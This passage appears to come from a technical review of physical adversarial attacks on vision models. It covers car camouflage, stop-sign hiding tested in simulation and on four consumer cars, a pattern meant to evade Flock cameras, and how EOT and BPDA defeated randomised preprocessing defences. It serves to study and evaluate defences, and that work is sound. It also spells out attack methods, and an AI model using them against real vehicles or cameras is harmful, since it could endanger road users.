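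| Detector | Coat made for YOLOv9 | Coat made for three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 50% | 68% |
| YOLOv11 | 42% | 63% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39% | 68% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31% | 60% |
| DINO | 19% | 57% |

The improvement is large, but the two added detectors were Faster R-CNN and a version of DETR, and every detector in the table belongs to the same family as one of the three. There are also no figures for randomly placed squares against these detectors, so the lowest rates for the first coat may have little to do with its design.

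Averaging over models can fail for the same reason as averaging over views. If two models call for opposite changes to the same part of the surface, their gradients cancel. If they call for nearly the same changes, the second model adds nothing. Liu and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity of the models' gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$S = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}$$

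A value of 1 means that the two models' gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The group chose four dissimilar detectors and rebalanced their gradients separately in each small region of the car's surface, rather than averaging them. Attacks built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than attacks built on mixed pairs. Adding a third and then a fourth model helped each time, but a fifth added almost nothing.

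The camouflage counts as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. On a 1:18 model car, it succeeded in 66% of cases against the four detectors used to make it. Surprisingly, it did better against detectors left out of the optimisation, succeeding in 73% of cases for convolutional networks, the older type, and 71% for transformers, a newer one. This is probably because the researchers chose four dissimilar detectors for the optimisation, which are hard to fool with one pattern.

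The test was also not completely blind, because the group chose the four detectors by comparing gradients across a pool that included the ones held back for testing. An attacker facing an unknown product couldn't make that comparison.

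## Do adversarial objects fool the cars and cameras in use?

Most of the experiments so far counted wrong answers from a single model, but in a car or a security camera that model is one part of a larger system. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial examples "a huge threat" to traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and other driving tasks. But a wrong answer in one frame doesn't necessarily make the whole system behave wrongly or cause anyone harm.

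A deployed system takes many pictures of the same object, and a tracker links the detections from frame to frame. The tracker typically starts to follow an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row, so isolated errors have little effect. The system may also store the positions of signs, check them against a map, or compare the camera's output with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A planner then decides whether to brake. Most of these steps make it harder to hide a real object, but storing detections can also make it easier to plant a fake one, because the system stores false detections too.

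### One frame, from different places

Even the result for a single frame depends heavily on where the camera is. The group behind *AdvScene* printed patches for a targeted attack on a classifier, stuck them on seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 300 photographs of each. The attack succeeded in 45% of the photographs, but the rate varied with distance and viewing angle:

| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
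|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | – |

A common shortcut is to rotate and shrink a flat picture of the patch and paste it into a photograph. For close, steep views, this predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real patch almost never worked. The group instead rebuilt each scene with Gaussian splatting, attached the patch to the reconstructed object and rendered new views. This predicted 46% overall, very close to the true figure. The errors were larger beyond 3 metres, where it predicted 42% and 35% instead of 25% and 20%, and cars see most signs from much further away.

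The group also reconstructed 28 street scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Success in these scenes depended on which way the camera was moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so only one direction of movement can turn the sign edge-on. Patches made without EOT worked from almost no view other than the one they were made for. Adding rotation, scaling and perspective to the optimisation produced most of the improvement, while adding only blur, noise and compression produced almost none.

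### From missed frames to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They printed five full-size signs, one of them using Eykholt and colleagues' method, and filmed them at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often each sign was found by the detector it was designed to fool. They then drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign and deleted detections at random to match those rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and speed control from the OpenPilot driver-assistance system.

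The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, averaged over the distance ranges, but the car never ran the sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked mainly from far away, where failing to detect the sign does little harm. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90% of frames.

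The average also overstates how well the attacks work. The highest score, 71%, was against YOLOv2, which never detected even a clean sign from beyond 20 metres. A clean sign would score 66% by the same measure.

The group then redesigned the attacks around the car. Earlier attackers had used EOT with sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but a real approach doesn't produce sizes evenly. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at constant speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames $F$ at each size follows

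$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

so a width of 30 pixels turns up four times as often as one of 60. The new attacks drew sizes in these proportions. They also covered only the distances that matter, from the point where the detector starts to find a clean sign down to the braking distance. A car that first detects the sign any closer can't stop in time anyway.

The car ran the sign in an average of 20% of runs with realistic sizes alone, 28% with the restricted distances alone, and about 70% with both. These averages exclude combinations of detector and speed in which the car didn't reliably stop for a clean sign. Even with both changes, the rate ranged from 10% to 100%, and the attacks were often weakest at 25 miles per hour.

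The finding that published attacks never work also depends on the simulated car. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes, one of the original attacks made the car run the stop sign in 20% to 50% of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. From 35 miles per hour, the car takes about 36 metres to stop with gentle braking and about 20 with hard braking. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack still works. The car hit a pedestrian wearing a published T-shirt pattern in 47% of runs, but the group gives no figures for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

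Deleting detections independently is also unrealistic, since misses in successive frames tend to be correlated. Every attack in this experiment was white-box, so it relied on knowledge of the model's internals that most attackers of a commercial car could not expect to have.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Members of the same group went on to test cars sold to the public. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models. They list five, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they tested. They drove each car at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, past stop signs and speed-limit signs with stickers meant to keep the car from detecting them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used three published methods to design the stickers against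 two public detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have.

Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one doing both. This gave 30 combinations of attack and function, and the group ran each three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% reported in the original papers for detectors the attacks were not designed for. One method had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' own test, but it failed on all four cars here.

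Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, whereas an ordinary tracker would typically have discarded it within three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign. A fake sign needs to succeed only once. If the approach contains $m$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, then

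$$P(\text{hide a sign}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{plant a sign}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97%. The group recalculated the success rates of three white-box hiding attacks using a more detailed version of this formula. The strongest attack's rate fell from 87% to 45%, and the other two fell from about 50% to 5% and 7%.

The formula treats the moments as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. Memory also doesn't explain the results on the four cars very well. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory.

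### Is the threat overstated?

These results support the view that copying a published pattern onto a stop sign will probably have no effect on a passing car. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2017 on much thinner evidence.

The tests are less reassuring about a determined attacker. On one car, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time, and an attacker who rents the same model can keep trying new patterns until one works. Also, when an attack failed in all three runs, the true success rate for that combination could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The group replies that every run gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that the results never varied between runs.

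But the car had that many chances partly because it was moving slowly. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and about three seconds at 35. If a car with sign memory has one chance per second to store the sign, and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability 0.9, the formula gives the attack a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 miles per hour and a 73% chance at 35. So the tests may understate the risk on an ordinary road. They also covered only hiding attacks, although by the group's own reasoning fake signs are easier.

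Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and they assume that one model represents everything its brand sells. The four cars tested are enough to reject the claim that printed stickers work against cars in general, but far too few to show that cars are safe.

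The only harm that either experiment measured was simulated collisions with a pedestrian. In the car-park tests, a successful attack meant only that a symbol was missing from the display, and a driver watching the road would still see the stop sign. The risk is greater if the driver relies on the display or if the car responds to signs by itself. A map might help in that case, but maps played no part in these tests because none would include temporary signs on a car-park roof.

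### A Toyota and a surveillance camera

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and identify passing vehicles by details such as make and colour. In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube car channel, drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past one of these cameras. They had covered the car in one of Swearingen's noRecognition patterns, which are meant to stop software from recognising people and cars. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

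Swearingen trained a model that generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. He says the resulting patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Fast Company Middle East (2026) reports that he ran about 31 million tests, but these were digital. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), Swearingen also examined the model file shipped on Flock's cameras, which would bring him closer to a white-box attacker than the researchers on the car-park roof were. He has a commercial interest in the result, as his Kickstarter campaign for clothing with the patterns had raised $194,103 by 4 September.

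Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out in August that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. The video, out by early September, supports a much weaker claim. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car with its body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

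Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so it is hard to say whether the pattern caused the result or whether a car with no visible windows looks less like a car. There appears to be no public response from Flock and no published independent test.

The pattern is meant to make cameras miss the car, because Swearingen wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked". Even if it worked reliably, its effect would be limited. The camera would still film the car, and the security blogger Graham Cluley notes that the pattern leaves the number plate uncovered because hiding it is illegal. The cameras also make harmful errors without any attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms. After one such error,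 police detained a motoring journalist.

### Stripes that change the distance

Some systems can be misled without any optimised pattern. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and estimates distance from how far each point shifts between them. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart, a point that shifts by $d$ pixels is at distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

The software therefore has to find the same point in both pictures, which is difficult if the surface has a repeating pattern. Suppose $fB = 120$, in pixels times metres, and a striped surface is 12 metres away, so the true shift is 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match equally well, but they put the surface at 24 and 8 metres.

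According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving system estimated that part of it was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger automatic braking, which could endanger anyone behind. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, but the announcement gives no success rates.

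This attack works without gradients, EOT or knowledge of a particular network, so there is less reason to expect it to fail on an unfamiliar product. Because an ordinary fence can have the same effect, Rampazzi's team treats the problem as one of safety as well as security. The researchers changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to those patterns, rather than training on more examples of stripes.

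## Why does transforming the input fail against an attacker who knows the transformation?

In 2017, the fragility of ordinary adversarial examples suggested a defence. Enlarging one such picture by 0.2% could change a classifier's label from "desktop computer" back to the correct "tabby cat", so a system that rescaled, cropped or compressed every picture before classifying it might undo most attacks, without the defender having to know which attack to expect. Two papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 took this idea furthest, and both reported good results on ImageNet.

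### Five ways to clean a picture

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on the network ResNet-50, which labels 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly:

- **Cropping and rescaling.** The software cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of a picture of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's 30 predictions.
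- **Bit-depth reduction.** It rounds every colour value to one of 8 levels instead of 256.
- **JPEG compression**, at quality 75 out of 100.
- **Total variance minimisation.** It discards about half of the pixel values at random and looks for the smoothest picture that fits the rest.
- **Image quilting.** It rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs. For each spot it finds the ten patches most similar to the original and picks one at random. (In some tests it always took the most similar one.)

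Total variance minimisation solves a small optimisation problem for each picture. If $m$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the rest, it returns the picture $z$ that minimises

$$\|m \odot (z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A faint, speckled perturbation adds a lot to that sum, so smoothing removes most of it.

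The attacker in these tests had the network's weights but didn't know about the transformations. Without a defence, four standard attacks succeeded nearly every time. Cropping restored accuracy to 40–60%, while total variance minimisation and quilting restored it to 30–40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the network on transformed pictures. Quilting then stopped 80–90% of attacks made with the original network, though the attacker in that test had access to neither the retrained network nor the transformation.

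Guo and colleagues considered better-informed attackers. They wanted a defence that was both random and non-differentiable, meaning that the attacker can't compute useful gradients through it. They expected a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to be weak because gradients pass through it. They argued that randomness would force an attacker to find one perturbation that works across the whole range of pictures the defence might produce, which is harder than fooling the network on a single picture. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), published a few months earlier, is a method for finding such perturbations.

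### 12,528 places to put a picture

The defence in Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, is simpler and needs no retraining. It resizes a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points on pictures that Inception v3 had labelled correctly.

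Random resizing and padding worked very well against an attacker who ignored the defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. With the defence, the network labelled 96.9% of the same attacked pictures correctly. An entry that combined the defence with adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) came second out of 107 in a defence competition at the NIPS 2017 conference.

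A resized picture $r$ pixels wide fits into the frame in $332-r$ horizontal and $332-r$ vertical positions, so the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would prepare for every possible pattern, but they called this "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never converge. They instead tested an attacker who prepared for 21 fixed patterns, made from five sizes placed in the corners and the centre. The lowest accuracy they measured on Inception v3 was 32.8%, against FGSM changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255.

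The Carlini–Wagner results from the same test show the problem with preparing an attack for a fixed set of patterns. The network was right only 0.6% of the time on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for, but 62.9% of the time on patterns drawn at random. In a smaller test with four possible positions, one pixel apart, the attacker prepared for three, and accuracy on the fourth was still 70.2%. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that their defence was strong. But the attack on a cat picture with five fixed zoom levels had failed in the same way, and EOT had fixed that with random draws.

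### From the turtle to the defence

The case against random transformations has four steps:

1. For each picture, the defence draws a transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$ and classifies $t(x')$.
2. An attacker who knows the defence can't predict which $t$ it will draw, but can draw as many samples from $T$ as they like.
3. EOT uses those samples to search for one $x'$ that makes the target class probable on average over $T$.
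4. If the average is high enough, the network gives the attacker's answer under nearly every $t$, so it no longer matters which one the defence draws.

Athalye and colleagues concluded from their turtle results that "the existence of robust adversarial examples implies" that such defences are insecure. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the fourth step of the argument is conditional. The turtle shows that a robust example exists for one distribution, one network and a perturbation that people could sometimes see. With a smaller perturbation budget or a wider distribution, as in one version of the four-pixel example, EOT can fail. A particular defence might have been safe at its stated budget, so somebody had to attack each one to find out.

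There were good reasons to expect the attacks to succeed. A defender can't make $T$ very wide without ruining the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Xie and colleagues enlarge a picture by at most 10% and shift it by at most 32 pixels, whereas flat images made with EOT had already survived scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, rotation, shifts and heavy noise on the same network. The main open question was whether a smaller perturbation would be enough.

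In early 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to reduce the accuracy of the defended Inception v3 from 32.8% to 0%, changing no pixel value by more than 0.031, or about 8 levels. Every attack also made the network predict a randomly chosen target class. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong under all ten randomly drawn patterns. This test is demanding, because a perturbation that worked under 95% of the patterns would fail it 40% of the time.

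### Why a few samples are enough

Xie and colleagues were right that using every pattern at every step would be slow, since each step would take 12,528 passes through the network. But with the 10 samples per step and 300 steps of Athalye's tutorial, the whole attack takes 3,000 passes, less than a quarter of what one step with every pattern would take.

When an attacker estimates a gradient from random samples, the error depends on how many samples they draw and how much the gradient varies from pattern to pattern, but not on how many patterns exist. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Each step of the attack also uses new samples, so the errors partly cancel across steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that 10 samples per step gave useful gradients against another random defence, which switches off some of the network's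 internal units each time it runs.

Sampling leaves most patterns unseen. If the defence picks a size and then a position, each uniformly at random, each of the 1,089 positions of a 299-pixel picture comes up about once in 35,000 draws. An attack that uses 3,000 draws will miss about 92% of them. The attack still works at the positions it missed, probably because a perturbation that has to succeed at hundreds of scattered positions can't depend on exact alignment at any one. A perturbation fitted to only three positions can depend on exact alignment at those three, which would explain why it failed at the fourth.

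The cropping defence of Guo and colleagues has even more positions, 18,225, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also broke it with EOT. Averaging the predictions from 30 crops makes ordinary classification more reliable, but it may also have helped the attacker, because it makes the output less random and closer to the average over $T$ that EOT optimises.

### Getting gradients through a step that has none

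Rounding causes a different problem for the attacker because its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. With 8 levels per colour, the permitted values lie about 36 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so raising a pixel value by 1 almost never changes its rounded value. If the attacker backpropagates through the rounding step, the resulting gradient is all zeros and doesn't show how to change the image.

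Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's solution, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), relies on the condition that keeps a preprocessor $g$ useful, $g(x) \approx x$. Because of it, the attacker can pretend, for the gradient only, that $g$ returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In practice, the attacker repeats three operations:

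1. Run the real preprocessor on the current image $\hat{x}$.
2. Run the classifier on the result and compute the gradient there.
3. Change $\hat{x}$, the unprocessed image, in the direction of that gradient.

The rounding example shows why such a crude substitute works. Suppose the attacker raises many pixels by 8 levels each, and their original values are spread evenly. About 22% of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 36 levels, while the rest round to the same value as before, so the average change is still 8 levels. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of many such pixels, rounding would barely weaken the attack.

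The attacker has to keep the real preprocessor in the forward pass. Replacing it with the identity there as well would mean attacking the undefended classifier. In the cases where Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried using the substitute in both passes, the attack failed completely or became many times weaker. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

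An attacker can combine BPDA with EOT when the preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are separate random runs of the preprocessor, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g_i(\hat{x})}$$

This defeated the two defences that Guo and colleagues considered strongest. A quilted picture contains only pixels that the attacker never touched, which is partly why they had hoped quilting would be safe. But the attacker still influences which patches the software picks, and BPDA works however complicated the quilting is, as long as the quilted picture resembles the original.

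Guo and colleagues' strongest defences had kept accuracy above 60% under a small perturbation. The new attack reduced it to 0% and produced the target class every time. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the perturbation. A table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value as 0.005, but the text gives it as 0.05, or 0.01 when divided by the image's own root-mean-square pixel value. The two figures in the text can't both be right, because pixel values never exceed 1 and so dividing 0.05 in this way would give at least 0.05. The table's 0.005 fits the 0.01 for an image of typical brightness, so 0.05 is probably a slip. If so, the attack changed pixel values by only a little more than one level out of 255.

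Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the five transformations separately, not the combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting that Guo and colleagues preferred. They cite earlier work showing that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part.

### Seven defences out of nine

Both defences had the same basic weakness. They made the gradient hard to use but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds:

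| Kind | What happens to the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | It is missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input | BPDA |
| Stochastic | It changes from run to run because the defence is random | EOT |
| Exploding or vanishing | It becomes uselessly large or small, often because the defence runs a long optimisation of its own | Rewrite the problem so that gradients don't have to pass through that optimisation, or use BPDA |

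To find out how common this was, they examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed, or at least argued, that their methods held up against white-box attackers. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Method | Test images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
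| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
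| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

(The $\ell_2$ budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel value. The others are $\ell_\infty$ budgets.)

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe six of the seven defences as completely broken, which here means an accuracy of 9% or less. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which, like PixelDefend, uses a generative model to clean the image. The inventors of local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure for spotting adversarial examples, had said they didn't intend it as a defence. The last two methods in the table train the network on adversarial examples instead of hiding the gradient. Their accuracies were far from perfect, but the three researchers couldn't push them below the figures in the original papers.

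Thermometer encoding shows that hidden gradients can also harm the defender. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each sudden step from zero to one, lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

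### Warning signs

Defenders don't always know that they have spoiled the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that should make them suspicious:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Extra knowledge shouldn't hurt the attacker. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%.
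- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.** An attacker who can change every pixel freely could simply replace the picture.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget shouldn't work better than following the gradient.
- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Everything allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

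Xie and colleagues' results show something like the first sign, since accuracy was 32.8% under one-step FGSM and 62.9% under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. But the comparison isn't clean, because FGSM used its full budget of 10 levels, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which makes its examples easier to disrupt.

A defence can also pass all five checks and still be weak, so the checks are more useful for exposing a bad test than for certifying a good defence. The paper that proposed them says they may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that defences that add random noise inside the network can pass the checks even though they often owe most of their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

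New defences kept failing in the same way. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined the two white-box defences presented at CVPR 2018, a large computer-vision conference. One moved pixels around and the other trained a denoiser. Existing attack techniques reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

### Can the defender keep the transformation secret?

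Guo and colleagues replied privately that their defence might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact quilting process. Their own tests had assumed much more secrecy, with an attacker who knew nothing about the transformation.

Others hoped that more complicated randomness would stop attackers from predicting the transformation. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each at a JPEG quality chosen at random from four options. Four networks, each trained on pictures compressed at one of those qualities, then vote on the label. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 1,444 blocks, so there are $4^{1444}$ ways to compress it. Das and colleagues mention BPDA as a possible threat, but their tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They report stopping up to 98% of attacks when that attacker has the weights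 of the network in use, and up to 94% when the attacker has only the original network and the defender uses retrained ones.

The following year, some of the same researchers tested SHIELD against better-informed attackers. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, didn't try to reproduce the random mosaic. Their attack compressed the whole picture at each of the four qualities, using a smooth approximation of JPEG, and averaged the scores of the four networks on all four versions. Sixteen combinations stood in for the 870-digit number. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 16 levels, and as the target the class that the network considered least likely:

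| What the attacker knows | Target class reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the random draws | 64.3% | 1.7% |
| The defence and the type of network, but no weights | 0% | 21.4% |
| Only the type of network | 0% | 38.1% |
| (No attack) | – | 63.3% |

Secrecy helped in this test. Without the weights, the attacker could cause errors but couldn't choose which ones. Hiding the defence as well preserved another 17 percentage points of accuracy, though SHIELD still lost 25 points to an attacker who knew only the type of network. The result without weights may overstate the defence's strength, because the attacker couldn't send queries, and Cornelius and colleagues expected query-based attacks to do better.

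Cornelius and colleagues also found a case of accidental secrecy. Adversarial images that should have fooled SHIELD kept failing against its public code because the code cropped every picture to its centre. This step belonged only in training, and the attacks weren't designed to handle it. The crop accounted for a significant part of the robustness that Das and colleagues had reported. Once Cornelius found it and switched it off, the images worked. A hidden transformation protects the system only until somebody finds it, and Cornelius and colleagues note that there are few enough known defences for an attacker to try them all.

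Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that some things can stay secret, but say that a convincing test should at least reveal the network type and training method, and allow queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### The same weakness in 2026

Simple preprocessing fails against attackers who prepare for it, even when their goal isn't a wrong label. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that run a small model on a device and send a picture to a larger model in the cloud only when the small model's confidence is low. The attack lowers that confidence so that more pictures go to the cloud, which can overload the service and slow it down for other users. With a budget of 8 levels, it raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

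Gu and colleagues then tried twelve preprocessing settings on 1,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-100 dataset. The settings were three strengths each of JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and random noise, plus a median filter, random resizing and padding, and rounding combined with median filtering. JPEG at quality 50 helped most against an attacker who ignored the preprocessing, but 85.6% of pictures still went to the cloud. When the attacker used EOT with eight samples per step, or BPDA with the identity as the substitute, at least 99.8% of pictures went to the cloud under every setting.

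The test is fairly easy for the attacker. Making a model unsure is simpler than making it give a chosen answer, and even random noise of 16 levels sent 90.9% of pictures to the cloud. None of the twelve settings included quilting or retraining the model on processed pictures, and the pictures never passed through a camera. Still, the results contradict a recent conjecture by DefQ's designers that defences like theirs, which round the input, would survive adaptive attacks.

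In this kind of system, the preprocessing even helps the attacker, because it also degrades ordinary pictures and makes the small model less sure of them. Depending on the setting, it lowered the model's accuracy on unattacked pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5.

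## Does adding more randomness rescue the defence?

The random preprocessing defences that failed in 2018 each relied on one or two kinds of change, such as resizing or cropping. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) uses 25 kinds. Its defence, BaRT, can reduce a picture's colour precision, compress it, zoom in, swirl it around a point, change its contrast or add noise. For each picture, the software picks several of the 25 at random and applies them in a random order, each at a random strength.

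The team could defeat each of the 25 on its own, but hoped that many weak defences would add up to a strong one. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article from the same project, gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each network labelled correctly:

| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
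| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The team's reported 24-fold gain compares the 36% in the last row with the adversarially trained network's 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the earlier result was close to zero, but 36% was still a big improvement. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 11 percentage points. With ten transformations, no targeted attacks succeeded.

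### Why BaRT looked like an answer to EOT

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that there are $n!/(n-k)!$ ways to pick $k$ of $n$ transformations in order. For 10 out of 25, that is about 12 trillion, before counting the different strengths. The number of combinations alone wouldn't stop EOT, which depends on how much the gradients vary. But BaRT also seemed to make the gradients vary a great deal.

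At each step of its attack, the BaRT team averaged the gradient over 40 random draws of the transformations, then compared the gradients of successive steps. The average cosine similarity between them, ignoring signs, fell from 0.28 without transformations to 0.016 with ten, so each step was almost at right angles to the one before. The team took this as evidence that no single perturbation could work across so many transformations.

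Another explanation fits equally well. Let $\mu$ be the true average gradient and $V$ the variance of the gradient from a single draw. An average over $K$ draws misses $\mu$ by an expected squared error of $V/K$, and two such averages have a cosine similarity of roughly

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + V/K}$$

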